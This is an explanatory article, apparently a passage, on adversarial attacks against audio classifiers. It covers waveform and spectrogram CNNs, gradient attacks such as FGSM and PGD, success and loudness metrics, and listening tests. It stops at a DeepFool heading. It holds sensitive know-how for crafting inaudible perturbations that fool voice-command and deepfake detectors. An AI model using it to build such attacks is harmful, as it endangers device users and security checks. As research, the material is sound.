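# Adversarial perturbations on audio: attacks on spectrogram and waveform convolutional networks

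## What do spectrogram and waveform networks take in, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An audio classifier assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spoken words, music genres or sources of street noise. Many audio classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters along their input and combine the responses, layer by layer, into a score for each category. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the recording, computed so that the network returns a wrong label although a listener still recognises the original sound. Most early research on these perturbations dealt with images. Audio adds a complication because engineers feed it to CNNs in two forms. A waveform network (1D CNN) takes the sequence of audio samples. A spectrogram network (2D CNN) takes an array of frequency content over time, which a fixed computation called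 the front end derives from the samples.

Spoken commands are a useful example for both kinds of network. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, describes a public dataset of 105,829 recordings, each a second long or less, in which 2,618 speakers say one of 35 words. Models trained on such data listen constantly for a trigger word. They run on the phone or smart speaker itself because streaming all the audio to a server would be costly and raise privacy risks. Warden chose ten of the words, including "stop", "go", "left" and "right", as useful commands for robots and connected devices, and a robot that mistakes "stop" for "go" is a hazard. Speaker verification and the detection of faked voices are exposed to the same kind of attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports tests on six detectors that read raw audio and six that read spectrograms. However, much of the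 direct evidence on whether an attack transfers from one kind of network to the other comes from music and environmental sound, so applying it to speech is partly inference.

### From samples to a log-mel spectrogram

A sample is one measurement of the sound at the microphone, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Warden's clips have a rate of 16 kHz, so a one-second "stop" is a list of 16,000 numbers. Each is a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767, which software commonly rescales to lie between −1 and 1. A waveform network takes this list as it stands. A spectrogram network takes the product of several further steps, most of which throw something away:

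| Stage | Array | Values | What is missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 16,000 | 16,000 | Frequencies above 8 kHz, half the sampling rate |
| Complex STFT | 61 × 257 | 15,677 complex numbers | The last 128 samples, if the software adds no padding |
| Magnitude | 61 × 257 | 15,677 | Phase |
| Mel bands | 61 × 64 | 3,904 | Detail within each band |
| Logarithm | 61 × 64 | 3,904 | Only values below a small floor that keeps the logarithm finite |

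These numbers come from using a window of 512 samples, a hop of 256 samples and 64 mel bands. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) used the same settings for music in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. At 16 kHz, the window lasts 32 milliseconds, within the 20 to 40 milliseconds that *Phase-Aware Deep Learning with Complex-Valued CNNs for Audio Signal Applications* (2025) gives as typical.

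The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) is the step that turns a list into an array. PyTorch's *torch.stft*, a function in a widely used machine-learning library, computes

X[ω, m] = Σₖ w[k] · x[m·H + k] · exp(−j·2πωk / N), with k running from 0 to N − 1.

Here x is the list of samples, N the window length, H the hop (the distance between the starts of successive windows), m the window number, ω the frequency bin number, w a curve that fades the ends of the window, and j the square root of −1. The computation takes 512 samples, fades their ends, measures how strongly they match a wave of each frequency, and then moves forward 256 samples.

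A one-second clip holds 61 full windows, or frames, the last starting at sample 15,360. By default, both PyTorch and librosa, a library for audio analysis, pad the clip at each end, which raises the count to 63. If a paper gives only its window and hop, readers therefore can't tell the exact shape of the array. (Koerich and colleagues' arrays have 431 frames for 110,250 samples, which fits the padded count.) Each frame has 257 frequency bins, 31.25 Hz apart, because the remaining bins only mirror these when the input is real-valued. A longer window would separate frequencies more finely but blur their timing. *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (Purwins, Li and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes this trade-off. Because the windows overlap by half, changing a single sample affects practically every frequency bin in two neighbouring frames.

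Every entry of the STFT is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of a frequency in that window, and its phase gives the wave's position in its cycle. The usual front end keeps the magnitude, or its square, and drops the phase. For example, reversing the sign of all 16,000 samples changes the input to a waveform network but leaves the magnitude spectrogram exactly the same. *An Investigation of the Effectiveness of Phase for Audio Classification* (2021) notes that phase is present in waveforms and complex spectrograms but missing from log-mel spectrograms. Some networks, such as those in *Phase-Aware Deep Learning*, keep the complex values, but this is uncommon in classification.

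The mel step pools the 257 frequency bins into bands spaced roughly the way people hear pitch. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard recipe: square the STFT magnitudes, pass them through overlapping triangular filters on the mel scale, and take the logarithm. With 64 bands, a filter near the lowest frequencies covers a bin or two and one near 8 kHz covers about twenty, so pooling loses the most detail at high frequencies. The result has a little under a quarter as many values as the waveform has samples. *Speech Recognition* (2018), which treats keyword spotting as image recognition, reduces the input further by shrinking the spectrogram of a one-second command to a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values.

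The logarithm discards almost no information, but it affects how much a perturbation changes the network's input. Because it turns ratios into differences, doubling the energy in a nearly silent cell changes the input as much as doubling it in a loud one, though it takes far less added sound.

### How filters slide over the two inputs

A convolutional filter is a small set of weights. In a 1D layer it lies over a stretch of samples, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, outputs one number and moves along:

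y[t] = Σₖ v[k] · x[t + k].

The first layer of Koerich and colleagues' waveform network has 32 filters of 512 weights each, which move along the waveform one sample at a time. Each filter would produce 15,489 outputs for a one-second command. The filters are gammatone filters, which divide sound into frequency bands somewhat as the ear does. Their weights stay fixed during training, while the other four convolutional layers learn theirs.

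The STFT is a bank of 1D filters whose weights are windowed sine and cosine waves, applied with a step of 256 samples, so both designs begin by filtering the waveform. However, a waveform network can learn its filter weights, and its first layer passes on the sign and fine timing of the response, which the spectrogram's magnitude step removes.

A 2D filter covers a small patch of the spectrogram:

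y[f, m] = Σᵢ Σⱼ v[i, j] · S[f + i, m + j],

where S is the spectrogram, f the band and m the frame. Koerich and colleagues use patches of three by three in their spectrogram network. Nine weights thus draw on three neighbouring bands over three frames, which together span 1,024 samples or 64 milliseconds of a 16 kHz command. The design comes from image recognition, and often the whole network does too. The classifier in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) is a ResNet50, an image architecture with about 24 million parameters, which sorts spectrograms of one-second commands into 12 classes with 94.56% accuracy.

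Purwins and colleagues point out that a spectrogram's two axes are unlike each other, whereas height and width in a photograph are much alike. Shifting a pattern along the time axis delays the sound, while shifting it along the frequency axis changes its pitch. The overtones of a voice also lie at multiples of one base frequency, often too far apart for a small patch of the spectrogram to cover.

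Waveform networks have a harder task in one respect, because they must learn useful frequency bands from very long inputs. *Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Raw Waveforms* (2016) reports that deep 1D networks with inputs of 32,000 samples performed about as well on environmental sounds as models with log-mel input.

Hybrids take samples, apply a bank of 1D filters, stack the outputs into a time-frequency array and then convolve in two dimensions. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) attacks two of them. ENVnet-V2 has two 1D layers followed by five 2D layers. SincNet+VGG19 learns only the lower and upper cut-off frequency of each filter and feeds the resulting array to VGG19, another image network. LEAF, a front end proposed by Zeghidour and colleagues, learns the filters, the pooling and the compression together, with a few hundred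 parameters. They found that it beat fixed mel filters across eight tasks, but Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, found that neither LEAF nor their own faster version consistently outperformed a fixed mel filter bank on six tasks.

For an attacker, a hybrid counts as a waveform network because its input is a list of samples and every later step is part of the network. Internally, it may still resemble a spectrogram network. LEAF, for example, squares the magnitude of its filter outputs, which discards phase much as a mel front end does. The convenient label "1D against 2D" therefore groups together differences between the two families in input, phase handling and architecture.

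### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Let x be a recording, y its correct label and f(x) the scores that the network gives to the possible labels. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that is small,

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where the bars stand for some measure of size and ε for the limit on it. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do: the highest score in f(x + δ) must belong to a label other than y. In a targeted attack it must belong to a label t that the attacker picked in advance. Turning "stop" into anything else is untargeted; turning "stop" into "go" is targeted. Tian, Long and colleagues, in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, let no sample change by more than 0.01. On a scale from −1 to 1 that is about 328 of the 32,768 steps on either side of silence.

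Targeted attacks are usually harder because they must produce one chosen word, while an untargeted attack on a 35-word classifier succeeds with any of the 34 wrong words. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) compares the two on Speech Commands by attacking the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which reads spectrograms but is not a convolutional network. A standard iterative attack succeeded on 45.65% of clips when untargeted and 12.63% when targeted. A trained generator of perturbations had almost equal success rates of about 94%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

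Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. In practice, a white-box attack on an audio network is computed using the network's weights and gradients. The gradient gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change raises the network's error. The attacker uses it to adjust the recording while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

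A transfer attack does not need the target's gradients. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a network the attacker controls, and then tries it on the target. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between white-box and black-box attacks, including those in which the attacker knows the feature representation. For audio, this would mean knowing whether the target has a front end and, if so, its window, hop and number of bands. An attacker who does not know this may well compute the perturbation on a spectrogram network when the target is a waveform network, or the reverse.

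### Which network, and which numbers?

Two choices are easy to run together here: which kind of network to attack, and which numbers to change. It seems natural to attack a waveform network by changing samples and a spectrogram network by changing its spectrogram, but the pairing is not forced. STFT, mel filters and logarithm are all differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient through them. Writing F for the front end and L for the error, Tian and colleagues give the gradient with respect to the samples as

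∇ₓL = (∂L / ∂F(x)) · (∂F(x) / ∂x).

For the one-second command, this converts 3,904 slopes, one for each spectrogram value, into 16,000 slopes, one for each sample. The attacker then changes the samples directly, without having to turn a spectrogram back into sound.

Papers are not always clear about whether the attacker perturbs the spectrogram or the waveform. Tian and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of attacks crafted on spectrogram networks partly to the difficulty of converting a perturbed spectrogram back into a waveform. That difficulty arises only if the attacker changes spectrogram values, so it cannot explain why a perturbation made directly to the waveform fails to transfer.

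| Network attacked | Values changed | Extra step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Samples | None | Abdoli and colleagues |
| Spectrogram | Samples | Carry the gradient back through the front end | Tian and colleagues |
| Spectrogram | Spectrogram | Rebuild a sound, with phase, if anyone is to play it | Koerich and colleagues |
| Waveform | Spectrogram | Rebuild a sound before the network can take it in at all | Koerich and colleagues, with a spectrogram network as surrogate |

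The change can also go elsewhere, such as the compressed code inside a neural audio codec, a network that compresses and decompresses sound. Bhattacharya and colleagues alter that code, and the codec's decoder then produces the samples.

Whether an attacker changes waveform samples or spectrogram values also determines what access the attack requires. An attacker who changes samples can submit an altered audio file. If the sound has to reach the device through the air, the attack must also work despite background noise and echo, so *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, treats digital and physical attacks on hearing separately. An attacker who changes spectrogram values without converting them back to audio has to insert them between the front end and the network. This requires access to the memory of the phone or speaker, and an attacker with that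 much control could probably overwrite the network's output label directly.

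## How is the strength of an attack measured?

Researchers measure an attack's strength by how often it changes the network's answer and how large or audible a change to the audio it needs. Neither figure means much alone, because noise loud enough to drown out the speech can make a speech classifier fail on nearly every clip. Researchers define both success and size in several ways, so two papers that report the same "90%" or "20 dB" may be describing quite different attacks.

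### How often does the attack succeed?

Suppose a network labels 855 of 1,000 spoken commands correctly. That is the accuracy of the network that Vadillo and Santana attacked in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (2019). A perturbation turns 600 of the 855 correct answers into wrong ones. Of the 145 answers that were wrong from the start, 60 change to a different wrong label and 85 stay the same. There are at least five ways to report this one result:

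| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | 255 / 1,000 | 25.5% |
| Drop in accuracy | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0 points |
| Changed predictions | 660 / 1,000 | 66.0% |
| Fooling rate | 600 / 855 | 70.2% |
| Error rate after attack | 745 / 1,000 | 74.5% |

All five are in use, often under the same name. Koerich and colleagues report accuracy after the attack. Vadillo and Santana (2019) count only clips that the network originally got right, which gives the fooling rate in the sense used here. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) describes the same measure as the percentage of recordings whose prediction changes, without mentioning whether the first prediction was right. Abdoli and colleagues also count changed predictions. The choice matters most where the network is weak. The 2019 network recognised only 66.42% of the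 words in its "unknown" category, so counting only the clips it got right excludes about a third of that category.

Another drawback of the error rate is that it includes mistakes the network would make without an attack. Bhattacharya and colleagues define untargeted success as the share of adversarial clips that are misclassified. Their classifier of city soundscapes has an accuracy of 76.65% on clean recordings, so a perturbation of zero would "succeed" on 23.35% of clips. For their speech-command classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 98.37%, that share is only 1.63%. By their definitions, accuracy and untargeted success should add up to 100%, but for a one-step gradient attack on street sounds they add up to 93.36%, so they probably did not count the same way throughout.

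Targeted success is the share of clips that receive the one label the attacker chose. Targeted success and accuracy don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a clip can also receive a different wrong label. In a targeted test of Bhattacharya and colleagues' codec-based attack, 77.65% of clips received the chosen word, 3.32% kept their original label, and the remaining 19.03% received another wrong word. An untargeted test would count that 19.03% as successes too.

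A targeted success rate needs a baseline, because the network may already give some clips the target label before the attack. Abdoli and colleagues' formula counts these clips as successes. With ten classes, a perturbation of zero would therefore score exactly 10% on average across the ten targets. When they tested targeted perturbations made for one waveform network on another, their main method scored below 15% in 16 of the 20 pairings. If those rates are averages over the ten targets, as their main results are, most of the apparent transfer in those pairings could come from clips that already had the target label.

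Transfer rates are further complicated because they involve two networks. The transfer rate is the fooling rate on the target, so it is calculated over the clips that the target originally labels correctly. Some experimenters might instead count only the clips on which the perturbation fooled the surrogate. If the target originally labels 800 clips correctly and mislabels 160 of them after the perturbation, the transfer rate is 20%. If 150 of those 160 are among the 500 clips that fooled the surrogate, the filtered rate is 30%. Both are legitimate, but the filtered rate is less useful to an attacker for predicting the result on an untested recording.

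### How large is the change?

Attack algorithms usually limit a perturbation δ by one of two norms. The maximum norm, or L-infinity, is the largest change to any sample, and the Euclidean norm, or L2, adds up the squares of all the changes:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

A one-second command might have 16,000 samples, each between −1 and 1. Changing every sample by 0.01 adds continuous noise with a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 1.26. Changing a single sample by 0.01 adds at most a faint click, which has the same maximum norm but a Euclidean norm of only 0.01.

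The Euclidean norm separates these two cases, but its value depends on the clip's length and the scale of the samples. Under the same limit, noise that fills three seconds must be 4.8 dB quieter than noise that fills one second. Vadillo and Santana set the limit at 0.1 in both of their papers. Their 2019 paper gives the range of sample values as −2¹⁵ to 2¹⁵, but on that scale a limit of 0.1 would not allow even one sample to change by one step. The limit makes sense only if the software first rescaled the samples to between −1 and 1.

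Dividing the Euclidean norm by the square root of the number of samples gives the root mean square (RMS), a kind of average size that doesn't grow with length. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the RMS of the recording x with that of the perturbation:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ)).

Vadillo and Santana write this with a factor of 10 and a ratio of powers, whereas Abdoli et al. and Koerich et al. use a factor of 20 and a ratio of RMS values, which they confusingly call "power". The two versions agree because power is the square of the RMS, and squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm. A reader who put these RMS values into the formula with the factor of 10 would get 10 dB where the papers report 20.

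Relative peak loudness uses the largest sample of each signal instead of the average:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(maxᵢ |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(maxᵢ |xᵢ|).

Vadillo and Santana print the formula without the absolute-value bars, as do Abdoli and colleagues, but the bars must be intended because a negative sample has no real logarithm. A quieter perturbation has a higher SNR and a more negative relative peak loudness.

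Now add the same perturbation, a change of 0.01 to every sample, to two recordings of "stop", one of them spoken closer to the microphone:

| | Louder clip | Quieter clip |
|---|---|---|
| RMS of the clip | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Peak of the clip | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Maximum norm of the perturbation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Euclidean norm of the perturbation | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| SNR | 20 dB | 6 dB |
| Relative peak loudness | −34 dB | −20 dB |

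The norms are the same for both clips, but the noise is 14 dB louder relative to the quieter one. A listener who turns up the quieter recording to match the other also turns up the noise. Noise within the same norm bound is therefore not equally audible on all clips, and a dataset recorded by thousands of volunteers on their own equipment will contain many quiet ones.

SNR accounts for the overall level of a clip but not for changes in level within it. A spoken command usually fills only part of a one-second clip. Suppose the word lasts half a second with an RMS of 0.1 and a peak of 0.5, the other half is faint background hiss with an RMS of 0.002, and the perturbation changes every sample by 0.005. The SNR over the whole clip is 23 dB and the relative peak loudness is −40 dB, which both look harmless. In the half second without speech, however, the perturbation has 2.5 times the amplitude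 of the background, an SNR of −8 dB, and a listener would hear a new hiss before or after the word.

Segmental SNR reduces this problem by averaging the ratios from short stretches, which would give about 9 dB for this clip. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser designed to force perturbations into the audible range. The paper uses segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality and then checks it with listeners.

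### How can a constant offset inflate the SNR?

Recorded sound swings above and below zero, but some attack software, particularly software written for images, requires values between 0 and 1. The usual conversion halves each sample and adds 0.5, so silence becomes a constant 0.5. Nobody can hear a constant, but it enters the RMS. A clip with an RMS of 0.05 around zero has, once shifted by 0.5, an RMS of

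√(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.5025,

which is ten times as large. Its apparent SNR rises by 20 dB although neither the speech nor the perturbation has changed. Subtracting the clip's mean before computing the SNR removes the error.

Abdoli and colleagues may have made this mistake. Their optimisation requires every perturbed sample to lie between 0 and 1, but they do not state which scale they used for the SNR. They limited the peak of the perturbation to 0.12 in some experiments and 0.2 in others, and the corresponding relative peak loudness is often exactly −18.416 dB or −13.979 dB. These are 0.12 and 0.2 in decibels, so the recordings in those experiments must all have peaked at 1. Street recordings do not all peak at the same level, so someone must have rescaled them, probably to fill the range from 0 to 1.

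Abdoli and colleagues' example clips also suggest an offset of about 0.5. One fixed perturbation, added to recordings of an engine, a car horn, an air conditioner, a siren and a drill, has an SNR between 25.8 and 27.0 dB on all five. The RMS of such different sounds would normally vary by more than this, even with equal peaks, but the offset would be large enough to mask the differences. Another kind of normalisation could produce the same numbers, so this isn't proof. If the offset was present, a reported SNR of 26 dB would correspond to about 6 dB for a clip with an RMS of 0.05 around its centre. The reported relative peak loudness would also be about 6 dB too favourable, because a clip that fills the range from 0 to 1 moves only 0.5 away from silence. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge that people could hear the noise in listening tests, which would be less surprising at an SNR of 6 dB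 than at 26 dB.

### Is a perturbation inaudible at 20 dB?

Two rules of thumb recur in this literature: people cannot hear a perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB or more, and a relative peak loudness between −15 and −45 dB is tolerable. Listening tests do not support either rule well.

Koerich and colleagues attribute the 20 dB rule to the 2019 paper *SirenAttack*. Participants in its online study each heard 20 clean and 20 adversarial clips from Speech Commands. They recognised the word in 93.5% of the clean clips and 92% of the adversarial ones, which is good evidence that the perturbations left the words intelligible. But 38.5% of participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. Koerich and colleagues' four listeners noticed a difference in every pair of music clips, even though one of the attacks averaged 20.19 dB. Abdoli and colleagues make the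 weaker claim that an SNR above 20 dB is "acceptable".

The range treated as tolerable, −15 to −45 dB, comes from earlier work and is so wide that it hardly separates good attacks from bad ones. At −15 dB the peak of the perturbation is 18% of the recording's peak, and at −45 dB it is about 0.6%.

The most direct test of such figures on spoken commands is Vadillo and Santana's listening study. They altered the waveform to attack a small convolutional network that reads mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed form of the mel spectrogram. For each of 12 classes (ten commands, "unknown" and "silence"), they computed universal perturbations meant to fool the network on any recording of that class. For seven of the classes, the best perturbation changed more than 70% of predictions on clips not used to construct it. Eighteen people then judged the perturbed audio, and Vadillo and Santana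 concluded that the conventional metrics do not reliably measure how similar the clips sound to people. The study later appeared in a journal as Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022). SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning From Being Fooled*, a summary on a security-research site, reports 36 listeners for that version.

Readers can hear the problem for themselves on a demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*. It notes that earlier work on speech recognition accepted a relative peak loudness below −32 dB, and it describes perturbations at such levels as "easily detectable". Each example carries two scores, one from the conventional metric and one from Vadillo and Santana's proposed evaluation:

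| Conventional metric | Proposed evaluation |
|---|---|
| −25 dB | −9 dB |
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
| −32 dB | −7 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB |

The columns differ by 16 to 27 dB, and they also rank the examples differently. The last example is the quietest by the conventional metric, but the second is the quietest by the proposed evaluation, so adding the same correction to every old figure would not make the rankings match. The University of the Basque Country, where both researchers work, explains that the proposed method takes into account, among other things, the parts of the audio where people notice a perturbation most. Vadillo considers the general problem unsolved and expects different types of audio to need different metrics.

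These findings concern universal perturbations, which have to be louder because one signal must work on many recordings. Vadillo and Santana chose them because their first trials, with a separate perturbation for each clip, gave results they considered "undoubtedly imperceptible". So a perturbation computed for one recording may well be inaudible, but the decibel thresholds in common use don't establish that it is.

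### What can a listening test show?

What listeners report depends a good deal on what they are asked. In *SirenAttack*'s study, most people could name the word and about half heard noise in the same clips. Vadillo and Santana describe two other studies in which researchers hid voice commands in songs. Almost none of the participants heard speech, but a considerable percentage noticed an abnormal noise. That result is good enough for an attacker who only needs people to ignore the sound, but it undermines a claim that the attack is imperceptible.

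In a stricter test, listeners judge whether two clips differ at all. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), 35 people judged 30 pairs, nine of which were identical. Identical pairs show how often people report differences that aren't there. The test also needs some pairs with an obvious difference, to detect participants who answer "identical" every time, perhaps because of poor speakers, and so make every perturbation look inaudible.

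In an ABX test, the listener hears clips A and B, then hears one of them again as X and has to say which it was. Guessing alone gives 50% correct answers. In a MUSHRA test, the listener rates the quality of several versions, with the original hidden among them. Vadillo and Santana point out that MUSHRA was designed for medium-sized differences in quality, such as those between coding systems, and that other standard tests exist for small impairments.

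Participants' hearing and headphones also affect whether they notice a perturbation, and researchers can't control either on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports a study run there, but claims only that the perturbed clips sounded plausible. It recommends a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones for any claim of imperceptibility.

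### Psychoacoustic masking and perceptual scores

A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time harder to hear. This effect, called masking, lets MP3 compression discard parts of a recording that few people miss, and an attacker can use the same model to decide where to put a perturbation. The model computes a threshold θ[ω, m] for each frequency bin ω and window m of the original recording, and the attacker keeps the power of the perturbation below it:

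PSD(δ)[ω, m] ≤ θ[ω, m],

where PSD, the power spectral density, is the power in that bin and window. The perturbation may then be fairly strong underneath a loud vowel but must almost vanish in a pause, which is where an ordinary norm bound does the most audible damage.

Keeping a perturbation below the standard masking thresholds makes it harder to hear but does not always make it inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used masking for perturbations that also had to survive simulated playback in a room. Evaluators reported hearing noise in 6% of clean clips, 83% of adversarial clips with masking and 100% of adversarial clips without it. In a separate comparison with the clean originals, they judged 71% of the masked clips and 95% of the unmasked ones to be different. Much of this audibility probably comes from the need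 to survive playback in a room, which requires stronger perturbations.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, responded by tightening the constraint. They attacked networks that remove noise from speech, rather than classifiers, to make the output unintelligible. They lowered all masking thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter, and added masking by sounds shortly before and after. After each step of the attack, they reduced the perturbation wherever it exceeded a threshold, without changing its phase. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then took an ABX test with 12 pairs, plus two aggressively attacked pairs as attention checks.

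The listeners were right 59% of the time on average, as expected if they heard the difference in 18% of trials and guessed in the rest. Schwarzer and colleagues found that this did not differ significantly from chance, with a lower confidence bound of 47.8%, after allowing for the same people judging the same clips. They concede that a less conservative test might have found a difference. A test with fifteen people, whose scores varied considerably, can't rule out a small audible effect, but it is much stronger evidence about audibility than an SNR. For attacks through a simulated room, the researchers had to relax the reduction to 6 dB, and a slight crackling became audible.

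Because listening tests are slow, researchers also use automatic perceptual scores. Schwarzer and colleagues used four, together with the word accuracy of a speech recogniser:

| Score | What it estimates | Does it need the clean recording? |
|---|---|---|
| STOI | Intelligibility of speech | Yes |
| ViSQOL | Audio quality, from a fixed formula | Yes |
| NISQA | Speech quality, from a neural network | No |
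| DNSMOS | Speech quality, from a neural network | No |

For an attack on a classifier, it is useful to compare the perturbed clip with the original. A good attack changes the label while barely changing the quality score. But a high STOI score doesn't mean that the noise is inaudible, because intelligibility and inaudibility are separate, as the participants in *SirenAttack* showed.

Neural networks that score speech quality are open to the same attacks. When Schwarzer and colleagues used such scores as the objective of their attack, the optimisation found outputs that fooled the scoring network instead of spoiling the speech. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* describes perturbations designed to shift a quality network's predictions. Training the network on such examples cut the shift by more than half but did not eliminate it. A neural quality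 score is therefore poor evidence of an attack's strength if the attacker optimised against it, though it is a reasonable check on attacks that never used it.

### What should a comparable report state?

A paper that reports a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) should name the reference signal, because processing may already have altered the version of the recording that the perturbation is compared with. Koerich and colleagues use a clip rebuilt from its clean spectrogram as the reference. This is harmless when the rebuilding is nearly perfect, but for mel spectrograms it gives SNRs above 40 dB for audio that was already noisy without the perturbation. The paper should also give the scale of the samples, whether the mean was subtracted, and the spread of SNRs as well as their average. In Koerich and colleagues' STFT experiments, the standard deviation is about 6 dB, so when the average is near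 20 dB, many clips are well below it.

The success rate should be plotted as a curve against SNR, because a single success rate at a single SNR is often not enough to compare attacks. In one of Abdoli and colleagues' comparisons, an iterative attack succeeds on 41.2% of clips at a reported 25.2 dB, and their own method on 87.6% at 20.4 dB. The second attack is more successful but also louder, and these two points don't show how well it would do at 25 dB. Bhattacharya and colleagues' comparison on Speech Commands is even harder to interpret, because they limit two of the gradient attacks to changes of 0.01 per sample, give no such limit for the trained generators, and report success and running time without any SNR. A generator's advantage might therefore come from a better search or from a louder perturbation.

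Researchers can draw the curve of fooling rate against perturbation size by scaling one perturbation or by computing a new one for each size. Vadillo and Santana use the first method, multiplying a finished perturbation by different factors and recording the fooling rate at each level. This takes little compute, but it may understate the danger, because an attacker who knew the size limit in advance could compute a perturbation for that limit and might fool the model more often.

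In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues test a gradient-based attack that makes individual frequency bands of a spectrogram louder or softer. They run the attack separately at each of several limits on the filter and plot the average accuracy of five trained copies of each network, with confidence intervals. They also compare the attack with a random search under the same limits. On Speech Commands, the attack did significantly better than random search against both networks they tested, but for one network on a dataset of musical notes the difference was not significant. Their limits apply to the filter, however, and they suggest an SNR bound and a listening study like Vadillo and Santana's as next steps.

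The control for an additive perturbation is random noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Some classifiers also fail on speech with random noise, so only the additional errors under attack are due to the attack's design. Matching only the maximum norm can favor the attack, because noise distributed uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 is 4.8 dB quieter than a perturbation that moves every sample by 0.01. A stricter control keeps the perturbation's frequency content but scrambles its phase, to test whether the network is reacting to the computed pattern or just to extra energy in certain frequency bands.

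## How are waveform perturbations made, and how well do they fool 1D networks?

The gradient of a waveform network's error has one value for each audio sample, so attackers can reuse image attack algorithms almost unchanged. The standard algorithms are the fast gradient sign method, its iterated forms BIM and PGD, DeepFool, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, each of which computes a perturbation for one recording. Attackers also compute a single perturbation for all recordings, train a second network to generate perturbations, or use methods that don't need gradients.

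### Why do tiny changes add up?

Take a single linear unit that multiplies each of the 16,000 samples in a spoken command by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each sample by 0.001. To raise the output as far as possible, the attacker adds 0.001 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.001 wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the output the same way:

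16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of samples:

√16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0013.

Both perturbations are equally loud, but the aligned one changes the output about 126 times as much. Random noise would have to be 42 dB louder to have the same effect. For a command with an RMS of 0.1, the aligned perturbation gives an SNR of 40 dB, while equally effective random noise would be louder than the speech. If the speech samples are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the speech typically contributes only about 0.13 to the output, so an aligned perturbation with 1% of the speech's amplitude can outweigh it.

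Over a small enough distance, a nonlinear network behaves roughly like a linear unit whose weights are the values of the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation for images in 2014, when they proposed the fast gradient sign method.

### Gradient sign attacks: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the aligned change from the example to a whole network. The attacker runs the recording x through the network, measures the error L against the correct label y, and computes the gradient of that error for every sample. Only the sign of each value matters:

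x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every sample with a non-zero gradient shifts by exactly ε, including those in the pauses before and after the word. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures the error against the desired label and subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it. On a linear unit, no perturbation with the same maximum norm changes the output more. On a real network, the gradient may change direction well before the samples have shifted by ε, and a single step can't correct for that.

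The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a sample has moved more than ε from its original value, the algorithm sets it back to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually works the same way but starts from a random point within the limit:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε,

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

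where Clip keeps every sample within ε of its value in x. Ten steps cost ten passes forward and backward through the network.

The step size also matters. Bhattacharya and colleagues set both the step size α and the perturbation limit ε to 0.01 and ran PGD for ten steps. A sample perturbed to the limit therefore returns to its original value as soon as its gradient changes sign, which leaves little room for fine adjustment. This may partly explain why their PGD attack produced the chosen word on only 12.63% of spoken commands.

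### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner: searching for the smallest change

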